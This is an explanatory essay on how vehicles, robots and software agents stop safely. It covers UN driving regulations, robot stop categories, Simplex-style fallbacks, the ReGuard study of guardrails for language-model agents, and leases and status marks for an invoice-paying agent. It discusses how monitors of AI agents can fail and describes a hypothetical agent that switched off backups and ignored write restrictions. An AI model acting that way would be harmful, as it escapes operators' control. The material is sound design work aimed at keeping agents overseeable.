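If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system starts what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. The delay gives someone who was watching a film time to look up and understand the traffic. The system may skip this delay after a severe failure, either of the vehicle in a way that would also affect manual driving, such as a loss of power, failed brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, or of an essential part of the driving system, such as an electronic control unit. A single failed sensor doesn't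 qualify unless something else is also making the system unsafe. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures will trigger an immediate manoeuvre.

During the manoeuvre, the system aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for very short periods, for example to jolt the driver to attention or after a severe failure. The hazard lights come on at the start and are replaced by the indicators only during a lane change. A system that can change lanes may do so only if this reduces the risk, and usually not in the first 3 seconds.

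These figures determine how much road the whole sequence uses. A car holding 130 km/h covers 361 metres in the 10 seconds before the manoeuvre. Braking at a constant 4 m/s² then takes 9 seconds and another 163 metres. A demand that anticipates a motorway exit therefore has to begin at least about 520 metres before it. At 60 km/h, the sequence takes about 14 seconds and 200 metres.

Once a minimum risk manoeuvre has brought the car to a standstill, the system switches off. The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off, the car may not move away without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine. After an emergency manoeuvre, in which the system brakes or swerves to avoid an imminent collision, the system keeps operating and the car may drive off again by itself. This difference makes sense, because a near miss caused by another road user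 is no reason to distrust the system, whereas a minimum risk manoeuvre happens only when the system has reached its limits and nobody has taken over, or when something has seriously failed.

An inspector can check most of these requirements with a stopwatch and a recording of the car's speed, but the choice of stopping place is harder to judge. The regulation requires an area that offers "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", which explicitly include system failures. The area can range from an emergency lane or hard shoulder to the car's own lane.

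### Regulation 185 and the mitigated risk condition

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved a much broader regulation, No. 185, which covers automated driving systems in general, in vehicles from cars to lorries and buses. It can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead reported that it would enter into force in about a month.

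Regulation 185 also takes a different approach from Regulation 157. The new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a *safety case*, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. This description comes from a summary by Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the proposal page of UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum.

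The new rules distinguish features that need a fallback user who can take over on request (ADSF-1) from features that don't (ADSF-2), according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. This is close to SAE's distinction between levels 3 and 4. If the fallback user of an ADSF-1 feature is missing or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state, as under Regulation 157.

An amendment in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) gives that state a new name, replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the draft's tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is weaker. A *minimal* risk is the lowest available, so one could ask whether the car could have stopped somewhere safer, whereas a *mitigated* risk is only lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of the old figures remain, however. The corresponding table in a parallel set of global rules, for countries that use a different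 system of approval, gives the deceleration as 4 m/s².

Regulation 185 specifies when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how it should get there or where it should end up. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* fills some of this gap. In a draft of its passage on end states, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. Acceptable examples are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. These cover nearly the whole range in the table above, and the passage doesn't require the vehicle to choose the best place it can reach.

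The guidance is unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents on vehicle regulation, lists it among the papers for the forum's session of 16 to 20 November 2026, and the drafters were aiming for adoption in March 2027. They have also disagreed about whether both kinds of feature should meet the same standard of behaviour towards other road users. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to a passage that suggested a feature without a fallback user could meet a lower standard. SAE proposed that both kinds should aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules after leaving their operational design domain. That would be stricter than ISO's standard, which allows breaking a traffic rule to reduce risk. A UNECE paper of 30 April 2026 then recommended leaving out another explanation of end states, because the experts had not fully explored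 how fallback differs between the two kinds.

Several countries have since asked for changes to the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada wants to call the end states "possible vehicle resting positions" and to require the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group want an ADSF-1 feature to go straight to its own fallback when there is too little time for a safe handover. They argue that a car shouldn't give control to someone who is unprepared. The United Kingdom has listed open questions about how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what duties follow once a vehicle has reached it.

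### Expected and attainable stops

J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition accepts almost any stop, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, argues that this makes the standard's automation levels circular. The condition's characteristics vary with the system failure, the operational design domain and road conditions. Suppose a car can stop only in its lane because its designers gave it no way to reach the shoulder. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can attain, then stopping in the lane qualifies, and the car reaches its minimal risk condition every time.

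A system is level 4 if it can reach a minimal risk condition without a human. If any stop counted as a minimal risk condition, every system that could stop reliably would be level 4, and level 3 would be empty. Yet the standard example of a level 3 feature is one that stops the car when the driver fails to respond but doesn't consistently move it to the shoulder. A software specification can be too loose in the same way. If it requires only that the invoice agent stop "in the safest state it can reach", an agent that freezes after sending a payment and before recording it meets the specification.

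Smith proposes to split the term in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the state the car can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. A level 4 system that can't reach the expected condition has failed, although it should still reduce the risk as far as it can. In each of Smith's three examples, a car with a level 4 feature stops in an active lane, turns on its flashers and calls for help.

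| What happens | Attainable stop | Expected stop | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| A blizzard or a crash makes a narrow road impassable | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| The car hits a deer and loses critical sensors | In the lane | On the shoulder | Yes |

If the driveshaft breaks, even a perfect driving system may be unable to move the car to the shoulder. After the deer strike, the car can still reach the shoulder, but the driving system can no longer detect whether the way is clear. The three stops look the same to people in the cars behind and differ only in what kept the car in the lane.

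Smith doesn't think every such failure deserves blame. A human driver blinded in a collision with a deer might also stop in the lane. But engineers can give a car spare sensors, which they can't do for a human. Some failures may be rare enough to accept, but Smith argues that they should still count as failures.

The split makes it possible to set a minimum standard. A car that can't or shouldn't finish its trip would have to stop outside the active lanes unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevented it. A badly designed driving system would face the same standard as a good one. For instance, if a system with too little backup power loses its main supply, the car should still stop outside the active lanes, even though it may not get there. The split also makes levels 3 and 4 distinct again, because the human is responsible for reaching the expected condition at level 3 and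 the system at level 4. The attainable condition remains useful for describing what a particular car will do when something goes wrong.

### How flexible the definition should be

The definition should stay flexible mainly because roads and faults vary too much for one answer. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated vehicles, ties the right stop to the reason for stopping and to the operational design domain, the conditions the vehicle is designed to drive in. An automated car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor (lidar) might do best to halt at once, since continuing would mean driving without a clear view ahead.

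Manufacturers also argue that detailed rules can prevent better designs. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, told the American regulator that it supports rules that define safety objectives and let manufacturers decide how to meet them. It has an obvious interest in that freedom. But in the same letter it complains that the requirement to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" has no objective measure. That complaint applies equally to a requirement to stop wherever the risk is lowest "under the given circumstances". If regulators leave the method open, they need a clear objective to judge the result against.

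Smith's proposal is compatible with most of this flexibility, because its expected stop also varies with the vehicle and the road. The remaining disagreement is about whether a defect in the driving system may lower the standard. If BSI's shuttle halts in a live lane, the halt can count as a minimal risk condition under BSI's entry. Smith would count it as a failure of the driving system if a shuttle with working sensors could have left the lane. Both could agree that the shuttle should halt, but the difference matters when someone later decides whether it needs a second lidar. Smith's approach is more useful for that decision, because a standard that falls with each defect gives the manufacturer no reason to fix the defect.

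China's new mandatory standard comes closer to setting a minimum. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a level 3 system must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. It must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, or at least within its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A level 4 system may stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027. Unlike J3016's definition, it takes account of obstruction as well as crashes. But the summary doesn't distinguish vehicle faults, such as a broken axle, from driving-system faults, such as a broken sensor, so a driving system that fails easily may still be allowed to stop in its lane.

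The UN's drafters tried another solution in July 2026, when they revised a passage on failures to achieve a mitigated risk condition. It now covers a system that doesn't reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer described in its safety case. This removes the circularity, because a system can fall short of a commitment made in advance. It doesn't guarantee a good stop, though, because the manufacturer writes the commitment. A car that can only stop in its lane could satisfy a safety case that promises nothing better, unless the approval authority rejects the safety case. The authority has little basis for doing so because, as SAE pointed out, the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop.

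One practical difficulty with Smith's proposal is deciding where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. Smith gives the example of a brake actuator, the part that physically applies the brakes. It might belong to either, depending perhaps on whether an ordinary car would have the same part. The line is even harder to draw in a vehicle designed for automation from the start, with all its systems closely integrated. SAE treats the two as separate but concedes that in practice they may share processors and code. Smith replies that J3016 already depends on this distinction, because it defines a failure mitigation strategy as a function of the vehicle rather than the driving system.

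Whether a stop is acceptable can depend on whether a loss of electrical power is classed as a failure of the driving system or of the vehicle. Smith attributes inadequate backup power to the driving system, so a car that stops in a lane because that power ran out has failed. Regulation 157 lists loss of power supply as an example of a severe vehicle failure. If an assessor applied that classification to Smith's scheme, the same stop would be acceptable.

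However, Regulation 157 does contain a workable test, which classes a fault as a vehicle failure only if it would also affect manual driving. This gives the answers Smith wants in two of the three examples, because a broken driveshaft would also leave a human driver stuck, whereas a human could still drive a car that had lost only its automated sensors. The third example, the blizzard, doesn't need the test because nothing in the car has failed. If the main power supply failed, an assessor could ask whether a person at the wheel could still have reached the shoulder. The test is harder to apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, which the UN's new rules also allow, because the assessor has to imagine a manual version of the vehicle and decide which of its parts would still work.

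## Carrying out a stop: methods from industrial and mobile robots

The vehicle rules mostly concern where a machine should stop. A builder also has to decide whether to cut the power at once or brake first, what will stop the machine if the main program has crashed, and how late a stop can begin and still prevent harm. Makers of industrial robots have worked through these questions in detail because their machines are strong enough to kill the people who work beside them.

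### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the motors' power. *Stop Categories*, a page from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, describes the three types. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to rest under control and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on.

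A category 0 stop depends on the least equipment. Once a switch cuts the power, the motors can't drive the machine, whatever the software is doing. But they can't brake it either, so it may coast until friction or a mechanical brake stops it. Schneider Electric, which makes motor drives, warns customers to keep people out of the area during that time. This stop suits a light arm with brakes that clamp when the power is cut, or a fault that means the motor drive can't be trusted.

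A Category 1 stop suits heavy or fast machines because the motors can slow them along a planned path, but the braking relies on equipment that may be faulty. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, describes the usual precaution of cutting the power after a delay. In Schneider Electric's version, the controlled braking does not count as safety-relevant, so a builder can rely only on the power cut. If an arm needs 1.5 seconds to brake and the delay is one second, the arm brakes for one second and then coasts.

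A category 2 stop suits short interruptions because the motors hold the arm in place and the robot can resume quickly. A robot may wait under power near a person if a separate safety function checks that it stays still and cuts the power if it moves. The latest American edition of the robot safety standard calls this a "monitored standstill", according to the trade publication The Robot Report. The advice from wenglor is to use category 2 only for changes of operating mode and not for stopping in danger. That is right for emergency stops, which must end with the power off, but too strict for robots in general.

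### Emergency, protective and normal stops

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in Part 1 and the complete installation in Part 2. The new edition of Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that both parts became harmonised standards in the European Union on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them can therefore presume that its robot meets the legal safety requirements they cover.

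A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. A safeguard triggers a protective stop, for example when someone walks through a light curtain, a row of beams across the entrance to the robot's work area. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* lets the installer choose category 0 or 1 for either kind of stop. Under ISO's definition, cited by the industrial software body OPC Foundation, a protective stop also "retains the programme logic to facilitate a restart", so the robot keeps its place in its work.

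The second part of the standard assigns each safety function a default level of reliability. The protective stop defaults to performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The emergency stop defaults to level c, which means fewer than three per million hours. It makes sense to require more of the protective stop because workers rely on it every time they enter the work area, often without thinking about it. The emergency stop helps only if somebody sees the danger and reaches the button in time, so it can back up automatic safeguards but can't replace them. A designer may choose other levels after a fuller risk assessment.

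The normal stop is for routine occasions such as the end of a shift, and the robot must not drop its load. According to IBF Solutions, the standard's drafters also wanted to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If the red button is the only way to stop a machine, people will use it for routine stops too. A company has the same problem if it can stop an agent only by killing its process.

### Reset and restart

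After a safety stop, a *reset* clears the stop condition, and a *restart* sets the machine moving again. Under the general rule for machine controls in ISO 13849-1, these are separate steps. A manual reset must be a deliberate action on a separate device, and it may succeed only if all the safety functions are working. It must not cause motion. It only allows the controller to accept a start command.

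Suppose a technician opens a gate, which stops the robot, and climbs in to free a jammed part. A colleague finds the robot idle, closes the gate and presses the reset button. If the reset also restarted the work, the arm would swing into the technician. Under the rule that a reset must not restart the robot, the colleague still has to give a separate start command, and if the reset button is well placed, they can see the whole work area before doing so. Controllers also respond when the button is released, not when it is pressed, so a jammed or taped-down button can't keep clearing stops.

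An emergency stop always needs a manual reset. A protective stop may clear automatically if the risk assessment shows that nobody can be standing undetected inside the guarded area. Keeping reset separate from restart is also useful for the invoice agent. If clearing a halt on payments also resent payment 121, the operator would have no chance to check the bank's list first.

### When cutting the power causes the harm

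A *fail-safe* system goes to a harmless stopped state when something in it breaks. Engineers often wire the machine to run only while current flows through the safety circuit, so a cut cable stops it just as the stop button would. A *fail-operational* system keeps enough function after a fault to reach a safe state, which a machine needs whenever losing power is itself dangerous.

A robot that lifts steel parts with an electromagnet drops them when the power fails. A gripper held closed by springs would keep its grip, so a design change can sometimes make a fail-safe stop possible. Brakes that lock an arm in place can also do harm if the arm has pinned someone against a table, so ISO's standard has a clause on moving the robot without drive power. An aircraft cannot stop safely in flight, so airliners with electronic flight controls carry several flight computers. If one fails, the others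 can keep flying the aircraft.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that physical actions are not atomic, meaning that they can be left partly done. Stopping one midway can create new risks, so an automation team should define and approve an exit in advance, even for cases where nothing is broken. For example, a robot may lose its authorisation to continue while it is lowering a heavy load. Finishing the movement may be the safest option, but it would be unauthorised unless someone had already approved it as an exit.

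A two-legged walking robot stays upright through constant small corrections by its motors, so a category 0 stop makes it fall, possibly onto the person whose approach triggered the stop. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable at rest. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

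The resulting draft is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1). It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", and it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier involved in the work, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028.

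According to The Robot Report, the IEEE study group, which had more than 60 members, wants measures of stability, test methods and standards for how a robot should respond to a fall. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, the group's leader, Prather, proposes that bodies such as ASTM and IEEE define how to measure stability, while ISO and others set rules for how a robot should behave when it becomes unstable. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found research on controlling a robot through hardware faults and falls, but found that the main safety standards were being adapted more slowly.

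Manufacturers, meanwhile, choose their own methods. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5, a humanoid warehouse robot from Agility Robotics that moves away, stands still or sits down when its sensors detect a person. A sitting robot has less far to fall if it loses power. But sitting down takes time, and the robot's motors, sensors and controller have to work until it has finished.

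### Watchdogs and the Simplex design

A machine that must keep working through a fault needs a way to detect that its main controller has failed. A *watchdog timer* is a countdown, usually in separate hardware, that the main program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the watchdog cuts the power, restarts the computer or switches to a backup. With a *heartbeat*, one component sends another a short message over a connection at regular intervals, and the second component acts when the messages stop.

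The heartbeat interval and the receiver's waiting time determine how long a crash goes unnoticed. If heartbeats come every 100 milliseconds and the receiver waits 300 milliseconds after the last one, it detects a crash after 200 to 300 milliseconds. A wait of 150 milliseconds would detect crashes sooner, but a single lost message would then stop a healthy machine.

A heartbeat shows only that the part of the program that sends it is running. An agent's harness can send heartbeats on time while the model repeats the same failed call. It is better to send a heartbeat only when the agent makes progress, such as completing an invoice, and to set the timeout longer than the slowest normal invoice takes.

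Neither device catches a controller that makes regular progress towards a bad outcome. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, addresses this. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify fully, with a simple, thoroughly tested one. The complex controller normally runs the machine. Before each command takes effect, a decision module checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards. If not, the simple controller takes over.

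The states from which the simple controller can still succeed form the *recoverable region*. Suppose a warehouse cart drives towards a wall at speed *v*, its simple controller brakes at a constant rate *a*, and detecting the problem and switching controllers take a time *t* in total. The cart is in the recoverable region if its distance *d* from the wall satisfies

*d* > *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 2 m/s, with braking of 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.4 seconds, the cart travels 0.8 metres before it starts to brake and another 2 metres before it stops. The complex controller can therefore keep control until the wall is 2.8 metres away, even if it has behaved strangely before that. Engineers have to prove that the simple controller, the decision module and the sensors work, but not that the complex controller is correct. If a sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by a metre, the simple controller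 takes over too late to prevent a collision.

### The time available

When the harm will arrive at a known time, the condition for a successful stop is

*detection time + switching time + stopping time < time left before harm*.

Suppose a light curtain stands 1 metre from the area a robot arm can reach, and a person walks through it at 1.6 m/s, a speed that machine-safety engineers commonly assume. The arm can reach the person after 0.63 seconds. The curtain takes 0.03 seconds to detect the person, and the controller takes 0.02 seconds to start braking. The figures for the arm are illustrative.

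| Arrangement | Stopping time | Total | Time left | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 0.40 s | 0.45 s | 0.63 s | Yes |
| Heavy load | 0.70 s | 0.75 s | 0.63 s | No |
| Heavy load at half the speed | 0.35 s | 0.40 s | 0.63 s | Yes |
| Heavy load, curtain 1.5 m away | 0.70 s | 0.75 s | 0.94 s | Yes |

With the heavy load, the arm alone takes longer to stop than the time available, so even a perfect sensor wouldn't help. The builder has to slow the arm or move the curtain. Because a heavier part can make a safe installation unsafe, ISO's standard includes functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance, and a mandatory annex on measuring them.

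The same calculation applies to software. If an agent queues a wrong payment at 16:50 and the bank releases its queue at 17:00, a judge that reads the log every 15 minutes may catch the error too late, however accurate it is.

### Training a monitor and a fallback together

Many AI agents have a *guardrail*, a filter that checks the model's output and blocks anything that looks unsafe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) argues that blocking is often the wrong response, because a model that refuses to steer a moving car may cause a crash. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, applies the Simplex idea to language-model agents, but learns both the monitor and the fallback.

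Training starts from a *failure margin*, which in the driving test is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the track. A negative margin means the car has crashed or left the track. For each possible action, ReGuard learns to estimate the smallest margin that would follow if the car then steered as safely as it could. A positive estimate means the car can still recover, so the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the best estimate. In the driving test, training also accounts for whether the car reaches its goal.

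The simulated car travels at a constant 10 m/s and can't brake. Every half second, a language model reads a text description of the car's position and surroundings and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. It has to pass two round obstacles and reach the far end of the track. Pandya and colleagues first let each system do all the steering:

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
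|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact knowledge of the simulation | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained to copy that controller's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on an AI judge's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Three other general-purpose models | 22.3–23.4% | 70.2–76.8% |

The first two systems learned from information that a real agent would rarely have. ReGuard performed nearly as well using only text and a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 had no special training for the task and little time to reason, and newer models may do better.

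Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a safeguard for three other language models, letting it intervene only when its monitor predicted trouble. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, trained to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm, when a real car would still have been moving at 10 m/s. The models reached the goal no more often with LlamaGuard than without protection, whereas ReGuard raised the success rate for all three.

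Adding a fallback to LlamaGuard hardly helped, even when the fallback was the model that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time on its own. This is because the car travels 5 metres per decision and has a turning radius of 12 metres, so if it is heading straight for the edge of the track, it can still turn away at 15 metres but not at 10. A monitor that checks only one step ahead detects no crash until the edge is 5 metres away, two decisions after the last chance to turn.

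This is good evidence that a monitor has to account for what its fallback can still achieve. It is weaker evidence for training the monitor and fallback together, because ReGuard's monitor also looked further ahead than LlamaGuard's. A monitor that looked further ahead but was trained for a fixed fallback, which is closer to the original Simplex design, might have done as well.

ReGuard also gives up the main advantage of Simplex, which is a fallback simple enough to verify. Its monitor identified only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover. Pandya and colleagues don't propose that language models should drive cars, and they offer no formal guarantee of safety. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm has occurred, which many agent tasks lack.

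A smaller test on a simulated shopping site is closer to the work of most software agents. The cart starts over a $50 budget and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout, so an agent that does nothing overspends. In one run, an unprotected Llama model used up its removals and left expensive items in the cart. ReGuard got the total under budget for seven of the eight starting carts, compared with four or five for the Llama models. GPT-4o also managed seven without special training, so a general-purpose model may be an adequate fallback for some familiar tasks. Eight carts are too few to show how often that is true.

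## Specifying the stopping states of a software agent

The shopping agent in ReGuard's test could easily back out by removing items from the cart, because nobody had paid yet. An agent halfway through a batch of payments has no easy way to back out unless its builder has prepared one. The builder should therefore list the agent's permitted *stopping states*. A stopping state is the condition in which an agent leaves itself, its task and the systems it has touched when it stops early. Each entry should be specific enough that someone inspecting a stopped run can tell whether it complies. "The agent stops safely" is too vague, but anyone with access to the bank and the ledger can check "every confirmed payment has a ledger entry".

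### What remains when the model stops

When the model stops, whatever the harness has set up for the task stays in place until someone or something removes it. The specification should therefore start with an inventory. To draw one up, the builder can go through the agent's tools one by one and ask what each can create that outlasts the run. For the invoice agent, the result might be:

| What remains | What can go wrong | What should end it |
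|---|---|---|
| A lock on the supplier ledger | Accountants can't post entries | The lock expires |
| A credential for the bank | A leftover process or a thief can still make payments | The credential expires, or the bank revokes it |
| A job scheduled to retry failed payments at 18:00 | It pays invoice 121 a second time | The harness cancels it |
| A child agent, started to collect missing supplier details | It goes on emailing suppliers for a parent that has stopped | The harness stops it together with its parent |
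| An open database transaction | It blocks other users | The database reverses it after a time limit |
| Unsent drafts | A colleague sends one that announces a payment nobody made | The harness labels or deletes them |
| People expecting a reply | They keep waiting, or assume the work is done | Someone tells them |

The harness should update this inventory throughout the run, recording each item just before creating it. If the harness crashes after recording a lock, for example, but before creating it, the inventory lists a lock that doesn't exist, which someone can quickly check. If the harness created the lock first, a crash could leave behind a lock that nobody knows about.

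The inventory should also list every protection the agent has switched off, such as backups, alerts or a spending limit. People tend to overlook disabled protections because they leave no object behind.

### A ladder of stopping states

Six stopping states, ordered roughly from the mildest interruption to the most severe, cover most of what an agent needs. A *unit* is the smallest piece of work that leaves all the systems consistent with one another. For the invoice agent, a unit is one payment with its ledger entry and email.

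| Stopping state | When it is safe | What it leaves exposed | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold before the next write | No unit is half done, and no deadline falls within the wait | Locks and credentials that the agent still holds | The operator |
| Finish the current unit, then stop | The remaining steps are short and unaffected by the fault | All later units | The operator and anyone waiting for later units |
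| Restore the earlier state | Every change is in a system that can go back, and nobody has since relied on it | Effects outside those systems | Everyone who has used the data since |
| Reduce to read-only work | The harness has removed the permission to write | Unfinished work, and any private data the agent can read | The operator and anyone relying on the agent to act |
| Hand over to a human | A named person has accepted the task and has the access it needs | Everything that gets worse until that person acts | That person and the user |
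| Cut all access | The agent's next actions could do more harm than the half-finished work | Half-done units, and locks that the agent can no longer release | The operator, security staff and the owners of every system involved |

A run can pass through several stopping states. For example, the invoice agent might finish invoice 121, hold before invoice 122, and then hand over the rest.

Finishing the unit before stopping, like braking a robot under control before cutting its power, relies on equipment that may be faulty. If the agent has misread the supplier's name, it will repeat the mistake in the ledger entry and the email. The harness should therefore carry out any routine remaining steps itself, using the bank's confirmation instead of the model's notes.

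Restoring the earlier state could be the most expensive option for the invoice run. If the harness restores the ledger from a copy made before the batch, it deletes 120 correct entries, while the 120 payments remain at the bank. An agent that later reads the ledger to find unpaid invoices would pay all 120 again. Restoring works well for a coding agent whose only changes are in its own copy of the files.

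Telling the model not to write doesn't reliably keep an agent read-only, because the model may not follow the instruction. Reading can also have side effects. A web request can leak private data in its URL, and opening a message may mark it as read, leading a colleague to assume someone has dealt with it. A read-only agent is still useful after a failure because it can compare the bank's list with the ledger and report the differences.

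The builder should pair each preferred stopping state with a simpler one that needs less equipment. This follows the vehicle designers' rule that a car trying to park should always be able to stop in its path. For instance, if invoice 121 is still unfinished after 90 seconds, the harness could block all further writes, mark the invoice's status as unknown and call a human.

### When an immediate halt does the most harm

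Cutting all access is the easiest stop to build, but it can be less cautious than it sounds. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer database to a new server overnight, one table at a time, and has switched off the backups because they slow down the copying. After six of the ten tables have gone live on the new server, a monitor detects unusually heavy traffic and cuts the agent's access. The backups are still off, and the other four tables are still on the old server.

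The shop keeps taking orders, but its data is now split between two servers and neither has a backup running. If a disk fails on either server, the company could lose everything customers have entered there since the last backup. The alarm was also false, because the heavy traffic came from the copying itself.

A better stop would be to finish the current table, switch on backups for both servers, confirm that each has completed one, and then hand over. That might take 40 minutes. The delay does little harm if the agent is copying slowly. But if it is deleting the original tables without checking the copies, the harness should stop it at once, because it destroys more data every minute.

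If the builder separates the agent's permissions, the harness can prevent further damage and still make repairs. For example, if the agent deletes tables with one credential and controls backups with another, the harness can revoke the first immediately and use the second to restore the backups. The harness must be able to do both without the model.

### Permissions that expire

An agent that has crashed can't release its locks or return its credentials. The usual solution is a *lease*, a permission that expires after a fixed time unless it is renewed. The bank or the ledger grants the lease, and the harness renews it as the work progresses. If the agent stops responding, the renewals stop and the lease expires, even if nobody has noticed the failure.

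Suppose the bank permission lasts five minutes and the harness renews it after each completed invoice. If the harness crashes, a leftover process can make payments for at most five more minutes, or about 15 payments at one every 20 seconds. A one-minute permission would reduce this to three payments. But if a slow invoice sometimes takes 90 seconds, a one-minute permission could run out between the payment and the steps that depend on it, leaving the invoice half-finished, which the builder wants to avoid. The permission has to last longer than the slowest invoice takes, and the harness should check the time left before starting each one.

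Expiry doesn't stop an agent that keeps working but does the wrong thing, because each completed invoice renews the permission. A limit on quantity helps. The permission might cover ten payments or €20,000, whichever comes first, with an independent check before the agent can make more payments. The bank, or a payment gateway that the agent can't alter, has to enforce both limits, because a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions depends on the model following it.

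A lock can also expire while the agent holding it is only paused. If a second agent then takes the lock, the first may resume and write to the ledger as if it still held the lock. To prevent this, the ledger can number each grant of the lock and reject any write that carries an older number.

The same idea works for protections that the agent switches off. In the server migration, the agent should have asked the backup system to pause for two hours instead of turning it off. The backups would then have restarted automatically unless the agent renewed the pause.

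### A status mark that others can see

When a permission lapses, the people affected may not find out. They need a *status mark*, a notice on the work itself that it is unfinished. In the ledger it could read: "Payment batch in progress. Last completed: invoice 120, at 14:02. Do not pay these invoices by hand. Contact the accounts desk."

When an agent pays a batch of invoices, its harness should mark the run as unfinished before the first payment and remove the mark after the last check, because a harness that has crashed can't write the mark. The mark should also show when the last invoice was completed. If it still shows 14:02 at 14:30, and an invoice normally takes 20 seconds, the reader can tell that the run has stalled.

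Other agents also need to be able to read an agent's stopping state. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, a guidance page for companies that run agents, recommends a similar arrangement for outside services, in which a fast shared store that every agent can read records whether each service is healthy, degraded or cut off. With a similar entry for each payment batch, a second agent could see that it should not start the same batch. AWS also warns against using fallbacks that lower the quality of the work without telling users.

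### The invoice run, expected and attainable

A builder can now compare the state a well-designed agent should reach with the state a particular agent can reach, a distinction Smith draws for cars. Suppose the company's current agent sends payments without idempotency keys, its harness can only kill the whole process, and its bank credential works until someone revokes it.

| What happens | What a well-designed agent should reach | What this agent can reach |
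|---|---|---|
| The operator orders a stop after invoice 120 | No unit half done, 80 invoices untouched, lock and credential released | The same invoices untouched if the kill comes before the next payment, but the credential still works |
| The operator orders a stop just after the bank confirms payment 121 | Invoice 121 complete, 79 untouched | Invoice 121 paid, but with no ledger entry or email |
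| No confirmation arrives for payment 121, and the bank accepts idempotency keys | The harness repeats the request with the same key, so invoice 121 is paid once | Payment 121 unknown, batch waiting for a human |
| No confirmation arrives for payment 121, and the bank doesn't accept keys | Payment 121 unknown, batch waiting for a human | The same |
| The harness crashes | The bank permission lapses within five minutes, and the status mark shows where the run stopped | The credential still works, and nobody knows until a supplier complains |
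| The agent starts paying the wrong accounts | The harness blocks payments at once and keeps read access to list the damage | The harness kills the process, and someone has to ask the bank what went out |

The company has something to fix in the agent wherever the last two columns differ. If they agree, as when the bank doesn't accept keys, a better agent wouldn't help, and the company would have to change banks or accept that a human sometimes has to investigate a payment.

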